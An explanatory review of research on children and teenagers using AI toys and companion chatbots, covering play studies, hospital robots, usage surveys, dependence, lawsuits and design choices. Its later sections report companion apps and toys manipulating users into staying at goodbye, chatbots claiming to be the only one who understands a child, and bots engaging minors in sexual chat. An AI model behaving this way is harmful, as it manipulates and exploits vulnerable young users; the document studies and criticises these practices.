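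*A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys*, by the same project, screened 346 search results and found only seven studies of toys for children aged five and under, with little or no evidence about effects on development or mental health. *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* (Spichak, 2026) reports that all seven dated from 2019 to 2022 and that the only toy in them that families could buy was the reading robot Luka. The studies therefore can't have tested a toy like Gabbo.

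### From curiosity to insults

The eight children in the Washington study were 6 to 11, old enough to object when a toy didn't listen. They first asked the three Curio toys about their names, birthdays and favourite things, much as they might ask a new classmate. When one toy said its favourite number was seven because seven is lucky, the children squealed and a girl hugged it. She was later disappointed that Gabbo had no phone number, because she wanted it to be able to talk to them at any time.

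Then the conversations started to fail. The toys were supposed to switch off at the words "go to sleep", so "go to bed" didn't work. They kept talking when children interrupted, and told children who wanted music to use the company's app. When one girl asked for a story and then told the toy to continue, it stayed silent or asked what she would like to do today. The children repeated themselves, spoke louder, and shook the toys or banged them on the head. Two boys tried saying "Stop. You're arrested", and one of them complained that his toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times".

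Some of the children called the toys ugly and dumb, and joked about throwing one into the ocean. The toys stayed friendly and often apologised. When a boy said he was smarter than his toy, it told him he was really smart, and he called it fake. When another boy accused a toy of being evil, it replied that it was fun. He asked whether that wasn't exactly what an evil person would say, and it answered, "You got me there." A third boy said repeatedly that he wanted to kill Grok, the plush rocket. The toy misheard this as something about killing rocks and carried on with unrelated information.

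Dangol and colleagues think the insults escalated because they had no consequences. Frustration is another possible cause. The boy who wanted to kill Grok also drew it in water as a "timeout", because it "did not work" and "did not listen". But the boy who called his toy fake did so just after it had flattered him. Better speech recognition would prevent much of the abuse if frustration is the main cause, but if the cause is a lack of consequences, a toy that recognizes speech perfectly and agrees with everything could increase the abuse. Both probably contributed, and the study had no comparison toy that could separate their effects.

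The setting may have encouraged insults too. The children played in groups, where calling a toy ugly gets a laugh, and they already knew the researchers. At home a child might be kinder to a toy, or just stop playing with it.

Children responded more calmly in a larger study, *If My Toy Could Talk*. During a two-week workshop, 76 children aged 7 to 9 at five elementary schools designed talking versions of their own toys. They mostly gave the characters kind personalities and supportive roles, and wrote rules for how the characters should treat people. When a character didn't behave as expected, children typically corrected it, persisted or tested it again, and few went back to change its settings. They may have been more patient because they had made the character themselves, or because a teacher was leading the lesson.

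### Comfort in hospital

The clearest evidence that a character can cheer a child up comes from hospitals, though in the best-known trial a person, rather than an AI, listened to the children. *Social Robots for Hospitalized Children* (Logan et al., 2019) tested Huggable, a robotic teddy bear, with 54 patients aged 3 to 10. It randomly assigned each child to a single 30-minute session with the robot, an animated version of the bear on a tablet, or an ordinary plush bear.

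A specialist in the hall spoke for the robot, watched the child through a camera and controlled its expressions, according to MIT News' *Study: Social robots can benefit hospitalized children*. Software raised the pitch of the specialist's voice to make it sound childlike. Another operator controlled the tablet bear remotely, and a staff member in the room acted as puppeteer for the plush bear. Every child therefore spent half an hour with a trained person, and the main difference was what the child saw.

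In Boston Children's Hospital's *‘Huggable,’ a social robot for kids, eases hospital stress*, children who met the robot reported more positive feelings than those with the plush bear, and parents thought their child's pain had eased. 92% wanted to play with the robot again, compared with 63% for the bear. The tablet did about as well as the robot on these questions. Wristbands that measured physical signs of stress suggested a modest benefit in all three groups, with no significant difference between them.

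Those percentages come from very few children. According to a later review, the robot group had 13 children and the plush group had 16, so 92% would be 12 children and 63% would be 10. Eighteen children had been assigned to the robot, but the researchers left five out of the analysis because of technical problems, trouble with the wristbands or fear of the robot. Leaving out frightened children makes a robot look more comforting than it is, and with groups this small, even one or two could matter.

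The trial also provides little evidence about whether software can comfort a child, because a person listened to the children, judged their mood and chose the replies. The results do suggest that the same kind of help can work better through a robot than through a plush toy. Logan suggests this may be because some children don't always want to talk to people and respond better to a robotic animal. The robot also seemed to draw families in, with parents joining the games without being asked, which is nearly the opposite of what people fear from AI toys.

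Later reviews combine Huggable with other hospital robots. *Socially Assistive Robots for Pain Management and Emotional Responses* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers 13 randomised trials with 619 participants aged 2 to 19. Eleven trials used only one session, and sessions across all 13 lasted 3 to 40 minutes. The results below combine the seven trials that gave enough data. A negative difference favours the robot.

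| Outcome | Trials combined | Difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 5 | −0.89 | −1.32 to −0.47 |
| Anxiety | 3 | −1.00 | −2.44 to 0.44 |
| Fear | 2 | −0.04 | −1.72 to 1.64 |
| Distress | 2 | −0.23 | −6.00 to 5.54 |

Only the result for pain is clear. The ranges for anxiety, fear and distress include both useful benefits and some harm, so these trials don't show whether the robots helped with those feelings.

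A newer review of robots used around surgery has nearly the opposite result. Kauppinen, Forsman and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Social Robots in Relieving Children's and Adolescents' Anxiety, Pain, Fear*, combined two studies with 302 participants and found less anxiety after operations. Across all seven studies in their review, they found little or no effect on pain, fear or stress. The two reviews cover different settings and only partly overlap, so they don't directly contradict each other. But neither result is very secure, because the benefit changes from pain to anxiety depending on which trials are included. Children also know whether they have met a robot, which may affect how they rate their own pain or worry.

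Some of these robots can help without understanding the child. In one Italian study of 60 children having minor surgery, a robot travelled with the child to the operating area, explained the anaesthetic and pretended to blow into a mask like the child's. Before the anaesthetic, the median anxiety score was 6 with the robot and 12 with the usual help from staff. The researchers assigned children by day of the week, so other differences between the days could have affected the result. Still, the robot could plausibly have reduced anxiety by distracting the child and showing what would happen next.

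Ongoing emotional support is harder for a character to provide, and there is much less evidence for it. Hsu and colleagues describe a trial in Iran with 11 children who had cancer. Six had repeated sessions with a psychologist and a robot, and five with only a psychologist. Anxiety, anger and depression improved in the group with the robot, but one unusually cheerful child could change the average in a group of six. In another small trial, with 18 hospitalised girls aged 6 to 16, pain and anxiety fell significantly when a parent and child used a robot together.

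Having other people join in may also help a child who is wary at first. *The pilot study of group robot intervention on pediatric inpatients* tested the robot dog aibo in a children's ward. Some children who had reacted badly warmed to it after other people joined in or after more than one session. The study was qualitative, based on what children and caregivers said and did, so it can't show how much of the change was due to the dog.

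Most of this support doesn't require a child to say what is wrong, and children rarely confided in the robots Tega and Nao. Many children looked after Huggable, a robot bear, by hugging it and offering it a pillow. Doing this may comfort a child even if the child doesn't confide in the robot.

A robot may be a less intimidating listener. The surgeon Dana Suskind told Spichak that children who are anxious about reading find it easier to read to a robot, but that they still have to learn to read in front of people. Similarly, a child could find it easier to say "I was scared" to a plush bear, but still have to learn to say it to her mother. A good trial of disclosure would need to measure whether practising with the bear makes that conversation easier or makes it seem unnecessary, and to last long enough for the novelty to wear off.

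### Whether children need friction

The Washington toys never sulked, hit back or walked off. Dangol and colleagues worry that this deprives children of the reactions they get from people. If a girl calls her brother ugly, he may cry or refuse to play, and she has to decide whether to make it up with him. If a toy answers the same insult with an apology, she doesn't face that decision. Over time, she might come to think that people will put up with insults too.

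Common Sense Media warns that companions that are always available and agreeable can make real relationships seem difficult by comparison. Suskind fears that children will "attach to machines more easily than one another" if machines replace vital exchanges with people. These worries are about lost time with other people as well as bad habits, since a toy that teaches a child nothing bad could still take up an hour she would have spent arguing with her brother.

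Children plausibly learn from quarrels, but it is less clear that a compliant toy undoes the lesson. Children have always done worse to dolls than call them ugly. Dangol and colleagues themselves cite research in which breaking toys and pretend aggression are part of how children explore limits. A talking toy differs from a doll in that it gives the insult a friendly answer. That answer could teach a child more than a doll's silence does. It could also confirm to an eight-year-old that she is dealing with a machine, for which different rules apply.

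Children using the Washington toys also had to rephrase, wait and try again far more than they would with a patient adult. But they were trying to get a device to work, which didn't require them to think about how somebody else felt. One boy went from polite requests to curt commands as the toy kept playing a song he didn't want.

The comics suggest that these children already knew a good deal about how to repair a friendship. The girl whose toy shared her secret expected an apology. In another strip, a toy calls a child a "cry baby". One girl drew herself confronting the toy and, when that failed, asking her sister for help. But these children were at least six. Goodacre is concerned about younger children, who are only beginning to learn what friendship means and have less experience to draw on when correcting a toy's example.

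Dangol and colleagues warn designers that habits learned with an AI toy could carry over to people, but they don't present this as a finding. They watched children with toys in two sessions and didn't observe whether the children were ruder to friends afterwards. The Cambridge review also lacks evidence on development for children under six, so neither study can show that such habits carry over.

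A proper test would randomly give families a toy that objects to insults, a toy that apologises, or no talking toy. After a few months, researchers could watch each child settle a dispute with another child. The group without a talking toy would help to show whether the toys take time away from people. A difference between the two toy groups would suggest that the toy's replies matter.

Dangol and colleagues ask whether toys should set limits or signal discomfort. Children's responses to the robot Robovie's protest at being put in a closet suggest that they take such objections seriously. A toy could give the child a consequence without claiming to be hurt, by ending the game or saying that those words would hurt a friend. Someone would still have to decide what counts as an offence. Spichak reports, for example, that Miiloo toys, which run on a Chinese language model, rebuke children who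 ask why President Xi Jinping looks like Winnie the Pooh.

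## From attachment to dependence

A child who confides in a character may also keep confiding in people, or may gradually stop. Nearly all the research on the second possibility concerns adolescents who use chatbots, and much of it does not distinguish between fondness, long hours of use and need.

### Nadia and the detective

Suppose Nadia, who is fifteen, talks to a chatbot that plays a sarcastic detective. For the first few weeks she just likes it. It makes her laugh, and if the app disappeared she would be annoyed for an evening. By the summer she is attached to it. She misses it when she is away, and she often goes to it for comfort after a bad day, although talking to her sister would help just as much.

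Heavy use means only that a child spends a lot of time with a character. Nadia might spend three hours a night with the detective because they are writing a novel together, and still sleep, do her homework and see her friends at weekends. If she is emotionally dependent, she needs the detective to manage her feelings. On a night when the service is down, she can't calm herself and doesn't think of going to her sister. Displacement means that a character gets time or confidences that would otherwise have gone to people, as when Nadia stops telling her sister about her bad days and tells only the detective. It can also happen without dependence, for instance if she skips band practice because the novel is more fun.

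A survey that counts hours will flag Nadia the novelist but miss a Nadia who talks to the detective for only ten minutes a night and can't sleep without them.

### What the surveys count

*Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, in February and March 2026. The children ticked the apps they had used, and the researchers classified the apps by how companies market them. Apps sold mainly for friendship, emotional support or romance, such as Character.AI, counted as companions, while ChatGPT and Gemini counted as assistants. By this definition, 8% of the children had ever used a companion, and 4% had used one in the past four weeks, while 78% had ever used an assistant.

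The 72% figure for American teenagers is based on a much wider definition. Common Sense Media described companions to them as digital friends or characters they could text or talk with whenever they wanted, and a teenager could apply that description to many products. In a 2026 American study that Herbert and colleagues also cite, O'Neil and colleagues asked participants aged nine and up about being understood.

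| Survey | Who the figure covers | What the question covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2026 | All children aged 10–12 | Ever used an app marketed as a companion | 6% |
| Australia, 2026 | All teenagers aged 13–17 | Ever used an app marketed as a companion | 10% |
| United States, 2025 | All teenagers aged 13–17 | Ever used a digital friend or character | 72% |
| Australia, 2026 | Users of any assistant or companion, aged 10–17 | Chatting about feelings or challenges | 22% |
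| Australia, 2026 | The same users | Hanging out or chatting about interests, "a bit like a friend" | 17% |
| Australia, 2026 | The same users | Started because they wanted a friend | 5% |
| United States, 2026 | AI users aged 9–17 | Sometimes feel that AI understands them better than most people | About 10% |

The 17% who hung out with an AI tool are about 13% of all the Australian children, more than the 8% who had ever opened a companion app. A good deal of friend-like use must therefore happen in ordinary assistants, and Nadia's detective could easily be a character in ChatGPT. This kind of talk also tends to develop gradually. Among children who had discussed personal matters with ChatGPT, only 9% had done so from the first time they used it, while 35% had started after using it "lots of times".

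Oddly, fewer than half of the companion users (45%) reported any personal or social use. Herbert and colleagues suggest that some children may have been reluctant to admit such use, which is plausible because the researchers recruited them through their parents. Only 43% of the parents whose child had used a companion knew about the use.

None of these surveys gives a figure for emotional dependence. In Australia, 16% of all the children used an AI tool at least daily, but many of them may have been doing homework. Some of the questions came closer to measuring it. Of the users, 8% said that a chatbot had tried to keep them talking when they wanted to stop, 5% that it had suggested it was the only one who understood them, and 4% that it had suggested they wouldn't be okay without it. Those answers describe what the chatbot produced, but they don't show whether the child was okay without it,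 which is what matters for dependence.

Occasional use may be the most common kind. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* cites a survey of Danish high-school students in which 82% of those who used AI for social support did so only a couple of times a month.

### How the loop would work

Researchers have proposed that dependence grows through a loop that begins with distress. Nadia's friends leave her out of a plan, and at eleven at night, with her sister asleep, she opens the app. The detective replies within seconds and takes her side. She feels better, and the relief makes her more likely to open the app the next time she feels like this. (Psychologists call this negative reinforcement: a behaviour becomes more frequent because it takes away something unpleasant.)

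The harm comes from talking to the detective instead of ringing a friend to ask what happened. Over a few months her friends invite her less, and she gets out of practice at awkward conversations. People start to compare badly with a listener who is never tired or busy. She now has more lonely evenings, and the detective is still available. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) summarises earlier research describing this pattern in long-term users, who often turned to AI companions because they felt lonely and could end up more cut off from people offline.

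Any of the steps could fail. The detective might help Nadia work out what to say to her friends, and the relief would then lead to more contact with people. One writer in the larger of Namvarpour and colleagues' two Reddit collections had practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and then found the confidence to tell a crush how they felt.

There is decent evidence for the relief itself, but it comes from adults. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* reports that talking to a companion can reduce loneliness for a while, particularly when users feel heard. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) compared talking to a companion with doing nothing, watching online videos and talking to a person, and also included a seven-day experiment.

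However, relief after each conversation may not reduce loneliness much over time. Thomas reports in *Texting a random stranger better for loneliness than talking to a chatbot* that first-semester college students who texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day for two weeks became about 9% less lonely. Those who messaged a chatbot became about 2% less lonely, the same as students who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. If something similar holds for fifteen-year-olds, giving up an evening with a friend to talk to the detective is a bad trade, even though each conversation helps.

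### Lonely before the first chat

The rival explanation is selection, meaning that teenagers who are already lonely and anxious seek out characters. Nadia's friends may have been leaving her out for a year before she downloaded the app, and she might have been just as lonely without it. In that case, taking the detective away would remove a comfort without addressing the cause of her loneliness.

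Both explanations predict that lonely teenagers will use chatbots more, so a survey taken at one moment can't show which is right. Many of the findings come from such surveys. In the Australian survey, 17% of children with a diagnosed mental health condition had used a companion, compared with 7% of children without a disability. De Freitas cites a study of students in which 90% of those using a companion chatbot were lonely, compared with 53% in comparable student populations. The adolescents who preferred a relational style were more anxious, which fits the same pattern.

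*Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* reports that adolescents who had experienced more emotional abuse were more anxious and more dependent on AI, perhaps because a chatbot's responses are predictable and nonjudgmental. But the study did not measure loneliness, support from other people or the reasons for using AI, so that explanation remains a guess. In PsyPost's *Do chatbots fill a social void?*, Arthur Herbener, who surveyed Danish high-school students about loneliness and chatbots, likewise warns that his results can't show what caused what.

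Studies that follow the same adolescents over time are more informative, and the best-known result suggests that poor mental health leads to dependence more than dependence harms mental health. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors*, which apparently discusses the same study, adds that wanting escape and company helped to explain the link.

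The Chinese result comes from one study, and "AI dependence" can also mean reliance on AI for schoolwork, as it does in *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress*. However, the role of escape and companionship in the Chinese result suggests that it is about more than schoolwork.

The selection and loop explanations can also both be true. Nadia may have opened the app because she was lonely, and still be lonely two years later because of the loop.

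### What studies of adults add

Most year-long research has followed adults. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used it intensively at the start tended to still do so, and they also used it more for company and confided in it more. At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being.

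This is the loop's missing step, and the size of it is worth working out. Each standard deviation of extra intensity went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.14 more well-being:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

That is roughly a third of a point on a scale like an IQ test's, where the standard deviation is 15 points. The habit could still have harmed a few people badly, but an average this small does not suggest that companions were ruining the typical user's social life.

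The direction of causation is uncertain too. Zhang and colleagues measured time with people only in the second survey, so they can't show that it had fallen. Adults who already saw few people may have turned to Character.AI for that reason. If such selection occurred, low well-being at the start should predict heavier use a year later, but their main equations don't include that path, so they can't compare the two explanations. 63% of the participants did not return for the second survey, mostly because they had left the platform that recruited them.

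Folk and Dunn tested both directions in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, which followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of chatbots for company predicted increased loneliness, which is consistent with the loop. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more use later, but use did not predict feeling less connected, which is consistent with selection.

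In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn accepts that lonelier people turn to AI, which she calls intuitive, and that doing so may make them lonelier, which she finds more surprising. The second claim may be right, since a single question about isolation could detect short-lived changes that a steadier measure misses. But the result changes with the questionnaire, and the analysis was exploratory, so the finding is not yet solid.

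Randomised trials avoid the selection problem because the researchers decide who uses the chatbot. De Freitas describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion every day or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This gives some reason to doubt that companions are inherently addictive. It is less informative about Nadia, because the loop should affect people who seek comfort, and people assigned to a chatbot may not want any.

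### How to tell the two apart in teenagers

The simplest test would be to survey teenagers every few weeks, starting before they first use a companion. If the loop explanation is right, Nadia's time with friends should fall after her use rises, and her loneliness should then grow. If selection alone explains the pattern, her loneliness should follow the same course as that of classmates who were equally lonely at the start but never used a companion.

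In a stronger test, researchers would recruit regular users and randomly choose half of them to stop for two months, with an adult checking on them. The first week would probably be unpleasant under either explanation, because breaking any comforting habit is. The eighth week would better distinguish the two. The loop predicts that the teenagers who stopped would have more contact with people by then, while selection predicts that they would be about as lonely as before and have lost something they liked.

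Character.AI created a crude natural experiment when it withdrew open-ended chat from under-18s in November 2025. Researchers could compare users who were seventeen and a half at the time with users who had just turned eighteen, though false ages and the use of other chatbots would blur the result. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which was not a study of teenagers, companion users chatted once a week with an unfamiliar, generic chatbot. From the third week, they began to see it much as they saw their own companions.

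### Two groups of Character.AI users

The fullest evidence about adolescents so far is what they write themselves. Namvarpour and colleagues searched 318 Reddit posts about Character.AI by self-described teenagers for six signs that researchers use to identify behavioural addictions: the activity dominates a person's thoughts, changes their mood, takes more and more time, causes distress when it stops, conflicts with the rest of life, and draws the person back after quitting.

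| What the post described | Share of the 318 posts |
|---|---|
| Frustration at their own use | 18.9% |
| Attachment to the characters | 13.5% |
| Putting Character.AI before everything else | 12.6% |
| Using it to cope with distress | 12.3% |
| Losing relationships or becoming more isolated | 7.6% |
| Going back after quitting | 4.7% |

Some users describe the loop almost step by step in their posts. One had repeatedly deleted the app and reinstalled it whenever they felt low. Another had stopped answering the friend who first showed them the service, and regretted it. A third reported 89 hours of screen time in a week. The loop seems to have run in reverse for those who quit because their lives offline had improved.

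The percentages are shares of posts, not of teenagers. They may be too low even for the people who wrote the posts, because someone asking how to quit has no reason to list every symptom. The search terms favoured posts about addiction, and the researchers' scheme counts attachment to a character as a sign that the character dominates the writer's life. Under that scheme, Nadia missing her detective on holiday would count as a sign of addiction.

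Namvarpour and colleagues conclude that teenagers who became overreliant on Character.AI were more likely to describe starting it for emotional reasons than for fun. This is true of the posts they studied, but the study had no comparison group of teenagers who used the service without trouble, many of whom may also have started for emotional reasons.

Blake, Carter and Velloso found a very different group of users on the same service. For *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, they read 4,172 introductions on Character.AI's official server on the chat platform Discord, along with 148 posts by users under 18. Half of the introductions, or about three-quarters of those that gave an age, were by users who said they were 13 to 17. Of the users under 18, 59% mentioned a character they had made.

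These users typically described a changing set of characters rather than one cherished companion. They took characters from whatever show they were watching, insulted bots to see what would happen, and wrote long adventures. One user's plot filled three books. Several thought the characters had improved their writing or creativity.

They also used characters for comfort, often ones meant for a particular situation, such as period pain, exam nerves or moving house. When one user felt down about a test, the character's advice included talking to a friend at school. Others made versions of an annoying sister or of false friends, apparently to replay situations from their own lives. The larger Reddit collection includes reports of similar benefits. One writer tried out different pronouns with a chatbot and came to understand their gender better. In the smaller collection, a teenager who had left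 school at 15 and seen many therapists credited Character.AI with giving them a reason to keep going.

The Discord sample is biased in the opposite direction from the Reddit sample. People who join an official server to request features and show off characters are enthusiasts, and someone who is ashamed of a romance with a chatbot is unlikely to mention it there. Blake and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that boyfriend and girlfriend characters, which are popular on the service, rarely came up. Both studies can be accurate about the people in them, and the same fifteen-year-old could even appear in both, posting about her novel on Discord and asking Reddit how to stop a few months later.

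Some benefits and costs are hard to separate, even within one account. In the larger Reddit collection, one writer felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing the chatbot wasn't real. Another had a panic attack on waking to find the site down. A third showed clear displacement, using the system almost daily while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people.

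### Severe harms and the lawsuits

Some reported harms don't depend on a bond. In the Australian survey, 4% of users said that an AI tool had suggested it was okay to do something that might hurt them or be bad for their body. Among teenage users, 7% had received nude or sexual images from one or taken part in sexual chat, though the survey didn't establish whether they had asked for it. On Discord and Reddit, young users complained of characters that made unwanted advances. One user had asked for a foster father, but the character she got kept trying to touch her character. Another told the chatbot that they were underage, but the sexual language continued.

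The most serious claims come from lawsuits in 2024 and 2025 that, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, linked the suicides of two minors to role-play with AI characters. In the best-known case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in a Florida federal court in October 2024 after the death of her fourteen-year-old son. He had engaged in fantasy role-play with a *Game of Thrones* character and had also discussed deeply personal matters with it. Garcia alleged that the company had built a product that drew him into an intense relationship and that it had failed to protect him.

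In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the case to go ahead. At that stage a court considers whether the claims would justify a remedy if they were true, without deciding whether they are. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families. Companies settle for many reasons, including cost and publicity, and neither the ruling nor the settlement determined whether the chatbot caused the boy's death.

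In August 2025 the parents of a sixteen-year-old sued OpenAI over his death. Their case concerns ChatGPT, which would count as an assistant in the Australian survey. OpenAI has denied responsibility.

Suicide rarely has a single cause, and one death can't show whether a teenager's distress came from a chatbot or led him to it. But a company's responsibility doesn't depend entirely on which came first. If the most troubled teenagers do seek characters out, they will tell them about suicidal thoughts more often than the characters' makers might expect, and a bad reply could do serious harm even if the chatbot played no part in causing the distress.

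### Children under 11

There is hardly any evidence about dependence in younger children. The Australian survey starts at age ten and groups children aged 10 to 12 together. In that group, 21% of those who used AI tools had hung out with one "a bit like a friend", compared with 15% of the teenage users. Friend-like use was therefore at least as common among the younger users, but that doesn't show that they needed the tools. O'Neil and colleagues' study includes children as young as nine. The dependence questionnaires hardly cover young children, and the few studies of generative AI toys were mostly limited to a session or two.

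Some younger children probably use services meant for teenagers. Character.AI's terms set a minimum age of 13, yet Blake and colleagues found characters from preschool programmes there, including Dora the Explorer, and a feature with singing and speaking characters that a child could use before learning to type. Only 22 of the 4,172 Discord introductions gave an age under 13, but this may be an undercount because children who give such an age are admitting to breaking the rules.

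The adolescent findings may not apply to young children, because a five-year-old has much less control over her evenings. Nadia can choose the detective over her sister every night for months. A small child usually has a parent nearby who decides when the toy goes away, and many children lose interest in a robot within weeks. But a parent can also cause the displacement. If a father finds that the talking rocket calms his daughter and hands it to her whenever she cries, she gets less practice at getting comfort from him, even though she didn't choose the rocket herself.

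A first study could ask families to put a talking toy away for two weeks and keep a diary of the child's distress and who they went to for comfort. A comparison group would do the same with a favourite plush animal, because small children also protest at losing ordinary toys.

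## Design choices and the rules on them

A parent can put a talking plush rocket away at bedtime, but its maker influences how easily the child lets go of it. The maker might program it to say goodnight or to ask for one more story. The table compares this choice with other common ones. Entries with evidence marked "speculative" are inferences from how the feature works.

| Feature | Likely effect on learning | Likely effect on dependence | Evidence and ages |
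|---|---|---|---|
| Task questions with correction | Modest benefit | Probably little | Good for same-day learning at 4–7; speculative for dependence |
| Open-ended chat | Little benefit for sums; may build rapport | Could take confidences away from people | Weak for learning at 4–9; teenagers' posts and adult surveys for dependence |
| Memory of earlier talks | No clear benefit at 9–12 | Slows the fading of the bond; effect on need unclear | Fair for closeness at 8–12 |
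| Declared affection | Probably none | May increase reliance | Mixed: more closeness at 11–15 in a reading task, no difference at 7–10 with a robot |
| Flattery | Harmful if it covers up wrong answers | Could increase it | Speculative, plus a few observations at 6–11 |
| Pleas to stay | None | Longer sessions; effect on need unclear | Good for longer sessions in adults; speculative for children |
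| Prompts to return | Could support regular practice | Probably more use | Speculative |
| Session limits | Little loss if tasks are short | Fewer hours, though not always less need | Speculative |
| Reminders that the character is an AI | May lower trust in what it teaches | Probably small | Fair for belief and closeness at 7–10, from spoken explanations |
| Referral to an adult | Little | Should reduce it if an adult responds | Speculative |
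| Shared use with a parent | Helps if the parent asks questions and corrects answers | Probably reduces it | Fair for learning in preschoolers; speculative for dependence |

### When a user says goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found a farewell in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chatbot data. The share passed half in some of the longest conversations. So the most involved users often announce that they are leaving, which gives the software a chance to respond.

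To see how companies use that chance, the researchers tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four messages with the app's character, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." After 200 farewells per app, two people judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. They counted 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. Flourish, a wellbeing app, had none. (The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average without Flourish.)

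The most common tactic was to suggest the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the character implied that leaving would hurt it, demanded an answer, or hinted at something the user would miss. In some, the character role-played physically holding the user back.

The researchers then tested five of these tactics on 1,161 American adults, whose average age was 42. Each participant chatted with a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye, as instructed. Jessie's reply depended on the participant's randomly assigned group. Participants could then leave or keep chatting.

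| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Messages the user sent afterwards | Seconds the user stayed |
|---|---|---|
| A plain, friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 |
| "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 0.98 | 43 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 |
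| Grabs the user by the arm and refuses to let them go | 1.59 | 63 |
| "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 |

De Freitas and colleagues report that manipulative farewells increased engagement by up to 14 times, though the average message counts give a ratio closer to 16. The ratio is so large mainly because people who got a plain goodbye sent almost no further messages. The most effective reply kept people chatting about 82 seconds longer. Someone who said goodbye once a day and stayed that much longer each time would spend about eight extra hours a year, though the tactic would probably stop working on most people.

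The promise of one more thing kept people talking by making them curious, and several of the other replies made people angry enough to answer back. They didn't stay because they were enjoying themselves. In 75% of 250 conversations that continued after the farewell, the user said again that they wanted to go. Many users were still polite. One participant whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST".

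Guilt had no measurable effect, which the researchers had expected after a single chat with a stranger. A child who has slept beside a toy for a year might feel a lot of guilt, especially since many children accepted the robot Robovie's complaint that its feelings were hurt. But small children often walk away from people mid-sentence, and some will do the same to a toy. An experiment with adults can't show which reaction is more common among children.

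### Toys that object to being left

The US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organisation, tested four AI toys marketed for children aged 3 to 12. Data Privacy and Security Insider lists them as Curio's rocket Grok, a teddy bear called Kumma and the robots Miko 3 and Robot MINI. Two of the toys "at times discouraged us from leaving" when the testers said they needed to go, according to the PIRG report as quoted by FlowingData.

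PIRG's own people tested the toys, but when New York's governor cited the tests in November 2026, *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (Faisal, 2026) described toys that acted upset "when a child had to leave". The tests are good evidence that a toy on sale to families can produce such replies. They don't show how often this happens when children use the toys at home, or whether the child then stays. Someone could estimate the frequency fairly cheaply by repeating the app audit with toys, using a few hundred scripted goodbyes for each one.

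Common Sense Media (2026) concludes that the toys Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 use deliberate bonding mechanisms that can create dependency. Its assessment has a similar limit because its testers used accounts set up for the purpose. Such testing can show how a toy encourages a bond, but finding out whether children become dependent would require following them over time.

### Why longer conversations pay

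An app with advertising can show more ads to people who stay longer, and a subscription app needs people to renew. De Freitas and colleagues describe companion apps as having sessions as long as those of games but losing many users over time. A manager who is losing users will probably ask designers to increase the minutes per user. A "Before you go" message would do that, but the manager couldn't tell from the minutes that most of the users were trying to leave.

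When a family buys a toy outright, every extra minute of conversation adds to the maker's computing costs and earns it nothing, so the maker may not mind if the child stops talking to the toy. A monthly fee gives the maker a reason to keep the child attached, since a parent who cancels has to explain to the child why the toy no longer talks. Common Sense Media objects that some toys exploit children's attachment through subscriptions. In its poll, 22% of parents wanted AI toys to serve as companions and 56% explicitly did not.

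However, money doesn't explain the whole pattern in the app audit. Chai carries advertising, yet it had fewer manipulative replies than Replika, which De Freitas and colleagues don't list among the apps with advertising. Flourish, the only app without paid extras, was the only one without manipulative replies, but it was also the only one designed mainly for wellbeing. Six apps are too few to separate these explanations.

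It is also possible that nobody at the company wrote or wanted the lines. Language models learn from text that includes stories in which people beg each other to stay, and users write many of the characters on these services. A user who creates a jealous vampire will probably get jealous replies when saying goodbye. The company can still filter out such replies for children, so their origin matters more for judging its motives than for deciding what it should do.

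Manipulation can also hurt the company that uses it. In the last of the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, the same tactics made people more likely to see the app as manipulative, to intend to leave it and to criticise it to others. Needy and coercive language provoked these reactions most strongly. A company that plans more than a month ahead therefore has a commercial reason to drop messages in which a character grabs the user's arm, but a weaker reason to drop those that promise one more thing.

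A company that wanted children to be able to leave could instead use its existing logs to count how many replies a character produces after a child says goodbye. A reasonable target would be one. Educational products need children to come back because skills take practice, but their makers could still judge the products by what a child remembers a week later. That measure would not reward keeping a child for an extra 82 seconds.

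### Flattery and invitations to return

Praise gives a child information only if it depends on her answer. If she says that three and one make four, "That's right!" confirms that she has understood. If she says five and hears "Great thinking!", she may become more confident in the wrong answer.

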